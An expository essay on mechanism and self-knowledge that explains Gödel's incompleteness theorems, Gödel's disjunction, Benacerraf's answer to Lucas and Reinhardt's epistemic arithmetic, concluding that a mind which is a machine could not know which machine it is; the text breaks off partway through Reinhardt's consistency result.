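# Whether a mind could know which program it is running

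## What does it mean to know which program a mind is running?

Mechanism, applied to minds, is the view that a mind is some kind of machine. In the 1930s, Alan Turing defined exactly what a machine can compute, and Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about the limits of what a system of axioms can prove. Their work made it possible to argue mathematically about a narrow version of mechanism, the claim that some computer program outputs exactly the theorems a mathematician could ever prove. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel asked whether the mathematician could find out which program it is, if such a program exists. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf asked the same question in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003), first published in 1967. Both concluded that finding out may be impossible.

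The mathematician here is idealized. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) sets aside the limitations and defects of actual people, along with every ability except proving mathematical sentences, so creativity, moral judgement and falling in love play no part. This idealized mathematician has unlimited time, paper and patience. Mechanism in the narrow sense is the thesis that some program lists exactly the mathematical sentences that this person can prove.

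### Programs, indices and formal systems

A program is a finite set of instructions, written as a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. One can therefore list all possible programs, shorter ones first and those of equal length in alphabetical order, and number them. A program's number is its index, usually written e, and anyone who has the index can recover the program by counting along the list. Some programs run forever and print sentences as they go. W_e is the set of everything that the program with index e eventually prints. Logicians call a set recursively enumerable if some program can list it in this way, given unlimited time.

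Being able to list a set's members is weaker than being able to decide what belongs to it. Suppose someone runs the program that lists W_e to find out whether a certain sentence is in the set. If it is, it will eventually appear. If it isn't, the person may wait forever, because the sentence's failure to appear so far doesn't show that it never will. For many sets, another program can give a definite answer every time, but for some sets no such program exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes this gap between listing and deciding as the abstract essence of Gödel's first theorem.

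For present purposes, formal systems and theorem-listing programs are interchangeable. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, chosen so that a mechanical check settles whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof. A program can therefore list the system's theorems by going through all finite sequences of formulas, checking each one, and printing the last line of every proof. In the other direction, the philosopher J. R. Lucas described in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) how to write a machine's operations down on paper, with its built-in assumptions as axioms and each operation as the application of a rule to earlier formulas. The record of the run is then a formal proof. So whatever is true of all formal systems has an exact counterpart for theorem-listing programs.

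### The two incompleteness theorems

The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms include basic facts about the whole numbers, such as that no whole number comes before zero, the rules for addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction. Induction says that if a condition holds for zero, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for a given one, then it holds for every number. This principle gives PA infinitely many axioms, one for each condition its language can express, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is routine.

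A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, there is a sentence in its language that PA neither proves nor refutes. Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and to sequences of formulas, so that "this sequence is a proof of that formula" becomes a statement about numbers, which PA can express. He then constructed a sentence, G, that is provably equivalent in PA to the statement that no number codes a proof of G. Suppose PA proved G. Some number would then code the proof, and PA would prove that such a number exists. That is equivalent to the negation of G, so PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and so G is true. To show that PA doesn't refute G either, Gödel needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence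 for which consistency is enough.

The second theorem concerns a sentence called Con(PA), which states in the language of arithmetic that PA is consistent: no number codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). The reason lies in the argument just given. Its conclusion was "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G", and the argument is elementary enough to carry out within PA itself. PA therefore proves that Con(PA) implies G. If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G in one more step, and a consistent PA cannot do that. (A proof of Con(PA) within PA would have been little comfort in any case. As the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out, an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.)

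Both theorems hold for every consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic, including PA and the strongest systems of set theory in use. Gödel's construction works the same way for all of them. Given the index e of a program that lists a system's theorems, one can mechanically write down the corresponding consistency sentence, Con(W_e). But the construction requires the index. Benacerraf imagines someone who has a black box and is told not to look inside. However long this person watches theorems come out, they have no way to work out the program, so they cannot write down its consistency sentence.

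A system is sound if it proves only true sentences. Soundness is easy to confuse with consistency, but it is a stronger condition. For example, if PA is consistent, it remains consistent when the negation of Con(PA) is added as an axiom, because PA cannot prove Con(PA). Yet the new axiom is false, since it amounts to the claim that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and there is no such number. The enlarged system even proves of each particular number that it does not code such a proof. A program that lists the theorems of this system will never print both a sentence and its negation, but it will print falsehoods forever. Lucas has a similar example, and he thought that a machine with this defect "would be no model for the human mind". In most of the literature, the idealized mathematician is likewise supposed to prove only truths.

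### What "my program" can mean

The phrase "my program" is ambiguous. It can refer to the set of sentences that a person can prove by any method. Benacerraf calls this set the person's deductive output, and he interprets "can" very broadly, so someone who spends a whole life on proofs and finishes only seventeen theorems may still have been capable of proving infinitely many. The phrase can also refer to an algorithm, the particular steps by which the person arrives at those sentences. Sometimes it refers to the physical implementation, the neurons or circuits that carry out the steps.

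Two different programs can produce the same output. Suppose program A prints 0, then repeatedly adds 2 and prints the result. Program B counts up from 0, divides each number by 2, and prints the numbers that leave no remainder. Their instructions differ, so they have different indices, say a and b, but both list the even numbers, so W_a = W_b. Anyone can write as many more programs with this output as they like by adding instructions to A that do nothing. Program A can also run on a laptop or in a child's head, and the list of numbers will be the same.

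The theorems about whether a machine can know itself concern its output, which can be specified by giving some program that produces it. Koellner says explicitly that only outputs matter to the debate. In this sense, a mind knows which machine it is when it knows of a particular program e that its output, W_e, is exactly the set of sentences the mind can prove. Program e need not resemble anything that happens in the brain.

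A person who wonders what program they run is presumably curious about their brain, but knowing an index for their output requires less knowledge, which makes a negative result stronger. Suppose a mathematician had a complete description of their own neurons, and could prove that these neurons carry out a certain algorithm and that the algorithm yields all of their mathematics and nothing else. That mathematician would also know an index for their output. If nobody can know such an index, nobody can have the fuller knowledge either. The theorems don't rule out partial knowledge of the brain, such as how people recall multiplication tables.

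### Provable by any means

"The set of sentences one can prove" still needs an explanation, because the incompleteness theorems concern only proof within a particular formal system. PA does not prove Con(PA), but other systems do. Koellner describes how second-order arithmetic, a stronger system that deals with sets of numbers as well as numbers, proves Con(PA). Third-order arithmetic in turn proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent using a form of induction that goes beyond PA's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it a common misunderstanding that Gödel discovered truths that cannot be proved at all.

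A sentence is absolutely provable if an idealized mathematician could prove it by any means whatever, without being limited to a particular formal system. The symbol for this is K, read "it is known that". Mechanism then becomes the claim that for some index e, the sentences in W_e are exactly the absolutely provable ones. Gödel's theorems do not settle this claim on their own. Benacerraf remarks that if absolute provability does coincide with derivability in some particular formal system, that is hardly a mathematical fact.

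K may not be a clear notion. Turing's analysis made "what a machine can compute" an exact concept, but Koellner sees little hope of doing the same for K. Philosophers disagree about how ideal the idealized mathematician should be. The usual assumptions are extravagant. They include in K every truth of elementary logic, and most of those truths have more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants these assumptions because he wants to show that certain arguments against mechanism fail. If they fail even for so powerful a mind, their defenders cannot object that he made it too weak. Everyone in the debate assumes that K is factive, meaning that whatever is absolutely provable is true.

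### Some machine, or this machine

"I know what machine I am" has a weak reading and a strong one, and a lottery shows the difference. Suppose the organizers sell a thousand tickets and the rules guarantee a winner. Before the draw, anyone who has read the rules knows that some ticket will win. Only someone who had rigged the draw would know of a particular ticket, such as number 417, that it will win. Introducing the name "the winning ticket" doesn't help. Everyone already knows that the winning ticket will win, but they can't use this to decide which ticket to buy.

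A mathematician might likewise know that some program's output is exactly what they can prove, but have no idea which program it is. No one can work out the program's instructions from the name "the program I am running", just as no one can work out the number from the name "the winning ticket". Or the mathematician might know, of a particular index e, that W_e is exactly their output. Logicians later gave each reading its own formula in a logic for K, and the two formulas led to very different results. The lottery comparison is imperfect because everybody can look up the winning number after the draw, while it is unclear whether anything could ever reveal which program the mathematician is running.

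Benacerraf took up the subject to answer Lucas, who claimed in 1961 that Gödel's theorem proves mechanism false. Lucas argued that any consistent machine that can do arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, so it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. We can see that the sentence is true by following Gödel's reasoning from outside the system. We can therefore do something the machine cannot, and since this holds for every such machine, Lucas concluded that the mind is not a machine. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist proposes a definite machine, Lucas finds a sentence it cannot prove, the mechanist repairs the machine, and Lucas finds a new sentence for the repaired one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide consensus that arguments of this kind fail. The standard objection goes back to Hilary Putnam, who made it in 1960 against an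 earlier version of the argument. Gödel's proof establishes only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional as well as Lucas can. To go further, Lucas must be able to tell whether any given machine is consistent, and there is little reason to think that he or anyone else can.

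## How did Gödel and Benacerraf conclude that a machine may be unable to identify itself?

Gödel gave the American Mathematical Society's yearly Gibbs Lecture on 26 December 1951 at Brown University in Providence. The lecture is available in Polish as *O pewnych zasadniczych twierdzeniach dotyczących podstaw matematyki i wnioskach z nich płynących* (Gödel 2018). He began by arguing that mathematics is inexhaustible. The sequence from arithmetic to second-order arithmetic, third-order arithmetic and beyond has no last level, because surveying the axioms accepted so far always suggests another. Gödel estimated that 99.9% of the mathematics of his day used only the first three levels, but each new axiom settles some problems about whole numbers that the earlier ones left open.

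When Gödel asks whether some problems are beyond all human proof, he has in mind Diophantine problems, which are about ordinary equations. Each equation is built from whole numbers and letters by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of the letters are unknowns and the others are parameters, and the problem is to decide whether the equation has a whole-number solution for every choice of the parameters. For x² = y, with x unknown, the answer is no, because there is no solution when y is 2. Most such problems are much harder, and every sound formal system leaves some undecided. The consistency sentence of a formal system can itself be rewritten as a problem of this kind.

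### A rule that nobody can certify

Suppose someone writes down a system of axioms and rules, and claims to see with mathematical certainty that all of it is correct and to believe that it contains all of mathematics. Gödel points out that this person contradicts themselves. Anyone who sees that the system is correct also sees that it is consistent, but by the second incompleteness theorem the system does not prove its own consistency. The person therefore knows some mathematics that the system leaves out. In a footnote, Gödel exempts someone who says only that they expect to find the axioms true one after another. This person does not contradict themselves, because they have not claimed to see that the whole system is correct.

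Gödel distinguishes objective mathematics, the set of all true mathematical sentences, from subjective mathematics, or K, the set of all sentences people can prove. No sound program lists all of objective mathematics, since it will omit its own consistency sentence. But some program might list K, so mechanism remains possible. Suppose program e does, so that the set it lists, W_e, equals K. The mathematician can then prove each sentence in W_e. If they could also prove that all of W_e is true, they could prove Con(W_e), the sentence stating that W_e is consistent. Con(W_e) would then belong to K, and so to W_e, but the second incompleteness theorem rules out a consistent program listing its own consistency sentence. So the mathematician cannot prove that everything the program lists is true, although it is all true and they can prove each sentence individually.

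The mathematician can prove each statement the program produces without being able to prove that the program is sound, but this couldn't happen if the program had only a short list of axioms. If it derived everything from ten axioms, the mathematician could prove all ten, observe that logic derives only truths from truths, and conclude that the program is sound. A program that matches K must therefore draw on infinitely many axioms, and no single argument available to the mathematician can cover them all.

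Gödel wrote that a mind with such a program would be a finite machine "unable to understand completely its own functioning", and that it would mistake this inability for a sign that it was inexhaustible. He meant "completely" in a narrow sense. In another footnote, he allows that people could fully understand how the thinking mechanism works physically, but not have the insight that it must always give correct, or even consistent, results. (He thought that they might still come to believe this on empirical grounds.) Hao Wang, a logician who recorded his conversations with Gödel, reports a later version of the remark, which Koellner quotes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. In that version, if a computer is equivalent to our mathematical intuition, then either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly. So the mathematician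 might have the right program and understand every line, but be unable to show that it never prints a falsehood.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel also concluded that either no program outputs exactly K, or there are mathematical truths that no human being could ever prove. This is now known as Gödel's disjunction.

Suppose that some program matches K, so that W_e = K. Everything in K is true, so W_e is consistent and Con(W_e) is a true sentence. By the second theorem, Con(W_e) is not in W_e, and therefore not in K. Its negation is false, so it isn't in K either. Nobody can therefore prove or refute Con(W_e) by any means. Rewriting it as an equation gives an absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problem, which anyone who had the index e could write down.

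Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He thought it held under any view of the foundations of mathematics that allows meaningful statements about all whole numbers. Both halves may be true, so there are three possibilities. Fano and Graziani (2011), in *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge*, list the three correctly, but elsewhere they write as though a mind that cannot prove every truth must be equivalent to a machine. That doesn't follow, because K could omit some truths and still be a set that no program lists.

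Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that no mathematical problem is absolutely unsolvable. As Koellner describes, he did not think he could establish either belief. He hoped that someone would resolve the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth, and that this would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. Until then, he claimed only the disjunction.

### What Lucas would have to prove

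Benacerraf's paper came out in 1967, 28 years before Gödel's lecture appeared in his collected works. It starts from an ambiguity in Lucas's claim that he can prove something a machine cannot. Benacerraf calls the machine Maud and its Gödel sentence H. Neither Maud nor Lucas can derive H from Maud's axioms. Lucas could add H as a new axiom and derive it from the enlarged system, but this gives him no advantage over Maud, which can prove that H is a theorem of that system. Lucas outdoes Maud only if he can prove H in the absolute sense, and Benacerraf found very little reason to think Lucas could do this for every machine.

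He was also unimpressed by the game in which Lucas finds a flaw in each machine the mechanist proposes. A human mechanist may be able to devise only fairly simple machines. Lucas could find a flaw in every one of these without showing anything about machines that no human could design.

Still, Benacerraf thought the incompleteness theorems might have some consequence for mechanism, and he tried to find it by giving Lucas's argument the best form he could. He wrote his version in twenty numbered steps and in the first person, so it concerns his own powers as a mathematician.

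Benacerraf defines S as the set of sentences that he can prove, in the absolute sense, so every sentence in S is true. S* contains S and everything that follows from it by elementary logic. He distinguishes the two sets because some deductions might be too long for him to follow, which could leave their conclusions out of S. Elementary logic never leads from truths to a falsehood, so everything in S* is also true, and S* is therefore consistent.

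With this reasoning, Benacerraf has proved that S* is consistent, so the sentence "S* is consistent" belongs to S. This does not yet conflict with the second incompleteness theorem, because the theorem applies only to formal systems and the argument has assumed nothing about whether a program could list S*. He can also prove that for every index x, if W_x is part of S*, then W_x is consistent, since any part of a consistent set is consistent.

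Now he supposes that there is a program, with output W, that meets three conditions:

- **9a:** Benacerraf can prove that W contains basic arithmetic. A weak system called Q is enough, which has rules for addition and multiplication but no principle of induction.
- **9b:** Benacerraf can prove that everything in W belongs to S*.
- **9c:** Everything in S* does in fact belong to W.

Condition 9c states the form of mechanism that Lucas wanted to refute, that some machine can prove everything Benacerraf can. Strictly, this is slightly weaker than mechanism, since S might be a part of W that no program can list. In that case Benacerraf would fail to be a machine because he proved too little. He must be able to prove what 9a and 9b state about W, but 9c only has to be true.

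### How the contradiction arises

Benacerraf can prove that any W_x that is part of S* is consistent. By 9b, he can also prove that W is part of S*, so he can prove that W is consistent.

Benacerraf cannot yet use this result with the second theorem, because "W is consistent" has two meanings, which he marks with different typefaces. So far it has meant that W never contains both a sentence and its negation. The second theorem is about Con(W), an arithmetical sentence that encodes the program for W. He can prove that the two meanings are equivalent for every program whose output includes Q, and 9a lets him apply this to W. He can now prove Con(W), so Con(W) belongs to S*.

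Everything in S* is in W by 9c, so W contains Con(W). Any program that has enough arithmetic and proves its own consistency sentence is inconsistent, so W is inconsistent. By 9b, Benacerraf can prove that W is part of S*, and he can prove only truths, so W is part of S*. S* is therefore inconsistent too. This contradicts his earlier proof that S* is consistent, so no program meets all three conditions.

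Lucas would say that 9c is the false one, and for some programs, such as PA, he is right. Anyone can check that PA proves Q's axioms, so 9a holds. Benacerraf can also prove PA's axioms. Induction has infinitely many instances, but he can prove them all with one argument, that counting up from zero reaches any given number. He can therefore prove that everything in PA belongs to S*, which is 9b, and so he can prove Con(PA). PA cannot prove Con(PA), so it does not contain everything in S*, which means that 9c is false and Benacerraf is not PA. Gödel's reasoning gives the same result for any other system that Benacerraf can prove correct.

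For other programs, Benacerraf may be unable to establish 9b. An example from Koellner is the system PA + R, which adds to PA the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The logician Georg Kreisel showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every whole number passes a certain test, which a computer could run on any given number. If the hypothesis is false, some number fails the test and PA can prove that it fails, so PA + R contains a contradiction. If the hypothesis is true, PA + R contains only truths. So PA + R is consistent exactly when the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The program for PA + R is easy to write, but nobody now knows whether the system is consistent.

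PA + R can't be the idealized mathematician's own program. If it were, the mathematician could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and the argument about PA would apply again. The example does show that someone can understand a program's instructions without knowing that its output is correct. Lucas's argument requires the mind to know that the output is correct for every program that might match it. Koellner observes that someone who could tell whether any given system is consistent could settle every question of the same form as the Riemann Hypothesis. No program can do that, so assuming that the mind can do it already assumes that the mind is not a machine.

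Benacerraf's argument therefore refutes only the combination of 9a, 9b and 9c. A mechanist can accept the contradiction and reject 9b. On this view, there is a program that proves everything Benacerraf proves, but he can't prove that everything it outputs is something he can prove. Rejecting 9a would also remove the contradiction, but that is harder to believe, because Q has only a handful of axioms. Someone with the program could run it until all of them had appeared, and then check that it goes on to derive their consequences. Benacerraf mentions the possibility of rejecting 9a and sets it aside.

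### Why the name of the machine matters

Benacerraf says the argument works only if W has what he calls a transparent name, one from which the program can be mechanically recovered. An index is such a name, but "the machine in that box" and "the machine I am" are not.

Suppose Benacerraf is a machine and applies the argument to himself under the name "the machine I am". Condition 9b looks trivial, because that machine's output is by definition what he can prove. He can also prove that its output never contains both a sentence and its negation. But he cannot derive the arithmetical sentence Con(W) from this, because that sentence must encode a specific program and the name doesn't specify one. He might be able to prove that the consistency sentence for his program is true, whichever program that is, without knowing which sentence it is. The second theorem implies that his program cannot print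 that particular sentence, and he has not proved it.

So a machine can assert its own consistency without contradiction, provided it does not do so by means of its own program. Benacerraf concludes that he may well be a Turing machine with a program so complex that he cannot find out what it is. Lucas, replying in 1968, questioned whether such an indefinite claim has any content. Benacerraf also admits that he could be an inconsistent machine, in which case the argument would not apply, because S* would not be consistent.

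The argument applies to any program that satisfies 9c, long or short, so it doesn't depend on complexity, though complexity is one reason a mind might not know its program. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, states the conclusion without referring to complexity: for every e, if a properly idealized version of a person is the machine with index e, then that person cannot prove that they are e. Shapiro says that Gödel made essentially this point, and that it complements Benacerraf's.

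### Copies

Benacerraf noticed that his result is stronger than "I cannot find out which machine I am". Condition 9c is that W contains everything in S*. The contradiction follows even if he does not know this and does not recognise W as his own program.

Suppose a colleague hands Benacerraf a printed program and says that it came from a factory in another country. The program happens to produce exactly what Benacerraf can prove, though he doesn't know this. Since 9c is true of it, he cannot prove both that the program contains basic arithmetic and that he can prove everything it prints. The same is true if he is given the program of another person with the same mathematical output. This limit is more serious than not knowing whose program it is. A mathematician who lacked only that fact could study the program like any other and prove that its output was correct. Benacerraf cannot, because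 that proof would already produce the contradiction.

One person to whom Benacerraf explained this concluded that psychology as we know it is impossible, because if we are not machines, it cannot explain us as machines, and if we are, there are things we can never know about ourselves or about anyone with the same output. Benacerraf declined to take sides. The conclusion seems too strong, since the argument limits what people could prove about the output of a program, and a psychologist could discover a great deal about how someone thinks without proving that all of that person's theorems are true. Gödel makes the same allowance in his footnote about the physical mechanism. Benacerraf summarized his own view by saying that if he is a machine, his nature bars him from obeying the Socratic instruction to know thyself.

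### The paradox in the appendix

Benacerraf then added an appendix that puts his own argument in doubt. It derives a contradiction from similar premises without assuming that anyone is a machine.

Number all sentences, as Gödel did, and let S now be the set of numbers of the sentences that Benacerraf can prove. Everything he can prove is true. He therefore accepts, for each sentence, that if its number is in S, then the sentence holds. By Gödel's method he can construct a sentence, with number k, which states that k is not in S. It amounts to "Benacerraf cannot prove this sentence". He then reasons as follows:

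1. If k is in S, then the sentence with number k holds, and so k is not in S.
2. Therefore k is not in S, since supposing that it is leads to the opposite.
3. But line 2 is the sentence with number k, and Benacerraf has just proved it. Therefore k is in S.

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other. The Gödel sentence for PA resembles this one, but it causes no contradiction because it concerns only proof in PA. PA cannot prove the counterpart of line 1, that if PA proves its Gödel sentence then the sentence holds, so a mathematician who accepts this counterpart is reasoning outside PA. Benacerraf's S covers every proof he could give by any method, so he has no position outside S from which to reason about it safely.

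The contradiction depends on two principles that sound harmless. The first is that Benacerraf can prove that whatever he can prove is true. The second is that if he has proved something, he can prove it. In his reconstruction of Lucas, he used the first to prove that S* is consistent and the second whenever he went from having proved something to claiming that it belongs to S. To rule out loose wording as the cause, he wrote the principles as axioms and a rule of inference and added them to Q. The resulting system is inconsistent.

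This is a serious problem for the main argument. Anything follows from contradictory premises, so they cannot show that 9a, 9b and 9c are the source of the trouble.

Fano and Graziani give a derivation much like the one in the appendix, developed from a version by the philosopher Charles Chihara, but they use it to argue for a disjunction like Gödel's. They assume that some program lists everything mathematicians can prove, and that mathematicians know what this program is. This lets them express "Mathematicians can prove it" in arithmetic and derive the contradiction. They propose to escape it by giving up one of the assumptions, so that either there is no such program or nobody knows it. But Benacerraf's version makes neither assumption. We can add a new symbol for S to the language of arithmetic without saying what program, if any, lists S, and Gödel's construction works in the enlarged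 language. Denying that we know our program would therefore not remove the paradox. The fault must lie in one of the principles about proof, or in the way they are expressed.

Benacerraf doesn't say which. He refers to a 1960 paper by David Kaplan and Richard Montague on a similar paradox about knowledge, and leaves the analysis for another paper. He hopes his principles will survive well enough to support the argument.

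This doubt applies less to part of Gödel's version. He claims that if W_e is in fact the mathematician's output, the mathematician cannot prove W_e correct. This requires that everything they can prove be true, but not that they can prove this about themselves. His further claim, that they cannot prove W_e to be their own output, does require that they can prove it, because a proof that W_e is their output gives them a proof that W_e is correct only if they can also prove that everything they prove is true. That is one of the two principles behind the paradox.

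Logicians later kept the principle while avoiding the contradiction. As Koellner explains, they treat K as an operator, which attaches directly to a sentence as "not" does, instead of as a property of the sentence's number. Gödel's construction then no longer produces a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not known". With K restricted in this way, William Reinhardt confirmed that an idealized mathematician might be a machine but could not know which one.

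## How does "I am some machine" differ from "I am this machine"?

Reinhardt expressed the difference in two formulas that use the same symbols in different orders. In *Absolute versions of incompleteness theorems* (1985), he proved that an idealized mathematician who satisfies four axioms about knowledge cannot know which machine they are. In *The Consistency of a Variant of Church's Thesis with an Axiomatic Theory* (1985), he proved that these axioms still allow the mathematician to be a machine.

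### The language and axioms of epistemic arithmetic

Reinhardt added one symbol to the language of PA. He wrote it as B, for "intuitively provable", but most later authors write K. Putting K in front of a formula gives another formula. If φ is a sentence, Kφ means that the mathematician knows φ, in the sense that they could prove it by some means. KKφ means that they know that they know φ. ¬Kφ ∧ ¬K¬φ means that they can know neither φ nor its negation, so φ is absolutely undecidable.

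K can also go in front of a formula with a variable, such as "x is even". K(x is even) is true of the number 6 if the mathematician can prove the sentence "6 is even", in which a numeral replaces the variable. A numeral for an index is a transparent name. Reinhardt's rules allow a description, such as "the smallest index of a program with my output", to replace a variable after K only if the mathematician can show that they could work out which number it describes. This restriction serves the same purpose as Benacerraf's demand for a transparent name.

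Epistemic arithmetic, or EA, has all the axioms of PA, with induction extended to conditions that mention K. It also has four axioms for K, in which → means "if ..., then ...":

- **K1:** Kφ, whenever φ is a truth of elementary logic.
- **K2:** If K(φ → ψ) and Kφ, then Kψ. The mathematician knows whatever follows from things they know by modus ponens, the rule that takes us from φ and "if φ, then ψ" to ψ.
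- **K3:** Kφ → φ. This is factivity: whatever the mathematician knows is true.
- **K4:** Kφ → KKφ. If the mathematician knows something, they know that they know it.

EA also assumes that the mathematician knows all of these axioms, including those of PA. An axiom can be true of someone who doesn't know it. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander 2012) gives the example of a person whose mathematics is limited to PA. We can say that PA is consistent and that this person doesn't know it. But we can't add that they know both facts, because they would then know that PA is consistent. In EA, putting K in front of any axiom gives another axiom, so whenever EA proves a sentence φ, it also proves Kφ.

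The mathematician therefore knows every instance of factivity, written K(Kφ → φ). This is called known factivity. It is stronger than K3, under which the mathematician never knows a falsehood, because it also lets them use this fact about themselves in their own proofs.

### The cost of making K an operator

Making K an operator on formulas rather than a predicate of sentences' numbers avoids the contradiction in Benacerraf's appendix, but it makes some ordinary statements hard to write. For example, "Every sentence I know is in W_e" refers to all sentences at once, and in EA we can only put K in front of one formula at a time.

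One solution is to use a schema, a pattern with a separate instance for each formula. Another is to add a predicate T, where T(x) means that x is the number of a true sentence. We can then express that a sentence is known by saying that the sentence with K in front of it is true. To avoid the liar paradox, T applies only to sentences that do not contain T. EA with this predicate and the standard axioms for truth is called EAT.

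### Three mechanistic theses

Reinhardt distinguished three versions of mechanism. In the formulas below, ∃e means "there is a number e such that", and K = W_e means that program e lists exactly the arithmetical sentences the mathematician knows.

| Thesis | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak mechanistic thesis (WMT) | ∃e (K = W_e) | Some program has exactly the mathematician's output. |
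| Strong mechanistic thesis (SMT) | K ∃e (K = W_e) | The mathematician knows that some program has exactly their output. |
| Super strong mechanistic thesis (SSMT) | ∃e K (K = W_e) | There is a particular program that the mathematician knows to have exactly their output. |

SMT is "I know that I am some machine", and SSMT is "I know that I am this machine". Under SMT, the mathematician knows that a suitable number exists. Under SSMT, there is a particular number that the mathematician knows is suitable. In the lottery, SMT is like knowing that some ticket will win, and SSMT is like knowing that ticket 417 will win.

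SSMT implies SMT, because someone who knows that a particular program produces their output can conclude that some program does. SMT implies WMT because whatever is known is true (factivity). Neither implication works in reverse.

In his paper on consistency, Reinhardt presented the theses as variants of Church's thesis, which says that people can calculate by a fixed method exactly what a machine can compute. His weak version says that if the mathematician can prove of every number with some property that it has that property, then some program lists exactly the numbers with the property. If so, whenever the mathematician could settle whether each number has a property, a computer could too.

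### Why nobody can know "I am this machine"

Suppose SSMT is true, and let p be a program that the mathematician knows to have exactly their output. The mathematician can then write a new program that runs p and prints the number n whenever p outputs a sentence of the form "n is not in W_n", where n is a numeral. Let e be the index of this new program.

Program e prints a number x exactly when the mathematician can prove that x is not in W_x. The mathematician wrote e and knows that p has their output, so they know this too. With ∀x for "for every number x", ↔ for "if and only if", ∈ for "is in" and ∉ for "is not in", we can write:

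K ∀x (K(x ∉ W_x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)

Alexander (2014), in *A machine that knows its own code*, calls the general pattern Reinhardt's schema. The schema has an instance for every formula with one variable, and a truthful machine that knows its own program knows all of them. Reinhardt needed only one instance to get a contradiction. With the formula "x ∉ W_x", we get it by asking whether e prints its own number:

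1. K(e ∉ W_e) ↔ e ∈ W_e. This is the known statement above, with e in place of x.
2. K(e ∉ W_e) → e ∉ W_e. This is an instance of factivity.
3. If e ∈ W_e, then K(e ∉ W_e) by line 1, and so e ∉ W_e by line 2.
4. Therefore e ∉ W_e, since supposing the opposite leads back to it.
5. The mathematician knows lines 1 and 2 and can follow the logic, so they know line 4. Therefore K(e ∉ W_e).
6. By line 1, e ∈ W_e, which contradicts line 4.

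SSMT is therefore inconsistent with EA.

The proof needs known factivity at line 5. If factivity were true but the mathematician didn't know it, lines 1 to 4 would still be correct, but the mathematician couldn't use line 2 in a proof and so might never know line 4. The sentence e ∉ W_e would then be true but unknown, which is consistent with line 1. Alexander later used this gap to construct a machine that knows its own program. The proof doesn't use K4, so we can't avoid the contradiction by supposing that the mathematician sometimes knows something without knowing that they know it.

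### Where the proof fails for "I am some machine"

Now suppose only that SMT is true. The mathematician knows that some program has their output, so they know that some program e prints exactly the numbers x for which they can prove x ∉ W_x. They can say "let e be such a program" and repeat lines 1 to 4. They conclude that some such program does not print its own number.

The proof stops at line 5, where the mathematician would have to prove the sentence e ∉ W_e with the actual numeral in place of "e". They called the program "e" without knowing which number that was, and they have proved only that some number fits, so they can't reach the contradiction.

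For the actual number e, the sentence e ∉ W_e is still absolutely undecidable. By line 4 it is true, so by line 1 the mathematician doesn't know it. They don't know its negation either, because the negation is false. If SMT holds, the mathematician can follow this argument too, so they know that some sentence of this form is true and that they will never prove it, but they can't tell which one.

WMT alone implies that such a sentence exists, but the mathematician may then not know that there is one. This agrees with Gödel's disjunction, according to which a mathematician who is a machine must leave some truths unproved. Reinhardt proved the disjunction within EAT in *Epistemic theories and the interpretation of Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (1986).

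### Knowing half of the answer

To know that K = W_e, the mathematician must know both that the program prints only statements they can prove and that it prints all such statements. Reinhardt's versions of the incompleteness theorems for absolute provability show what follows from each half alone.

Suppose first that the mathematician knows that a program is correct. That is, for every sentence φ, they know that if F(φ), then φ, where F(φ) means that the program prints φ. They can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "the program does not print ψ". If the program printed ψ, then ψ would be true, and so the program would not print it. The mathematician concludes that the program does not print ψ, which is equivalent to ψ. They therefore know both ψ and that the program does not print it.

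This is Gödel's point about the person who claims to see that a system of axioms is correct and contains all of mathematics. Reinhardt's theorem is more general. As Cheng (2019) states it in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, F can be any property of sentences that the language can express, even if no program lists the sentences that have it. If K were a predicate, we could choose F to be K, and we would get the contradiction in Benacerraf's appendix again.

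Suppose instead that the mathematician knows the program is complete: for every sentence φ, they know that if Kφ, then F(φ). They can easily know this about a program that prints every sentence, but that program is inconsistent. By Reinhardt's other theorem, the mathematician can't know that any such program is consistent, and they know they can't.

To prove it, we can take a sentence ψ equivalent to "the program prints ¬Kψ". If the mathematician knew ψ, then by K4 they would also know Kψ, so the program would print Kψ. But ψ would be true, so the program would also print ¬Kψ and be inconsistent. Therefore, if the program is consistent, the mathematician does not know ψ.

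A mathematician who knew that the program is consistent could give this argument and conclude ¬Kψ. They would then know ¬Kψ, so the program would print it, which makes ψ true. They could follow that reasoning too, so they would know ψ. This contradicts ¬Kψ, so they cannot know that the program is consistent.

### A mathematician who is a machine

Reinhardt proved that WMT is consistent with EA using an interpretation of K, suggested by the logician M. H. Löb, that makes the axioms and WMT true together. Under this interpretation, Kφ means "φ is true, and a chosen formal system proves φ", and any K inside φ is interpreted the same way. Reinhardt's system was PA with a truth predicate.

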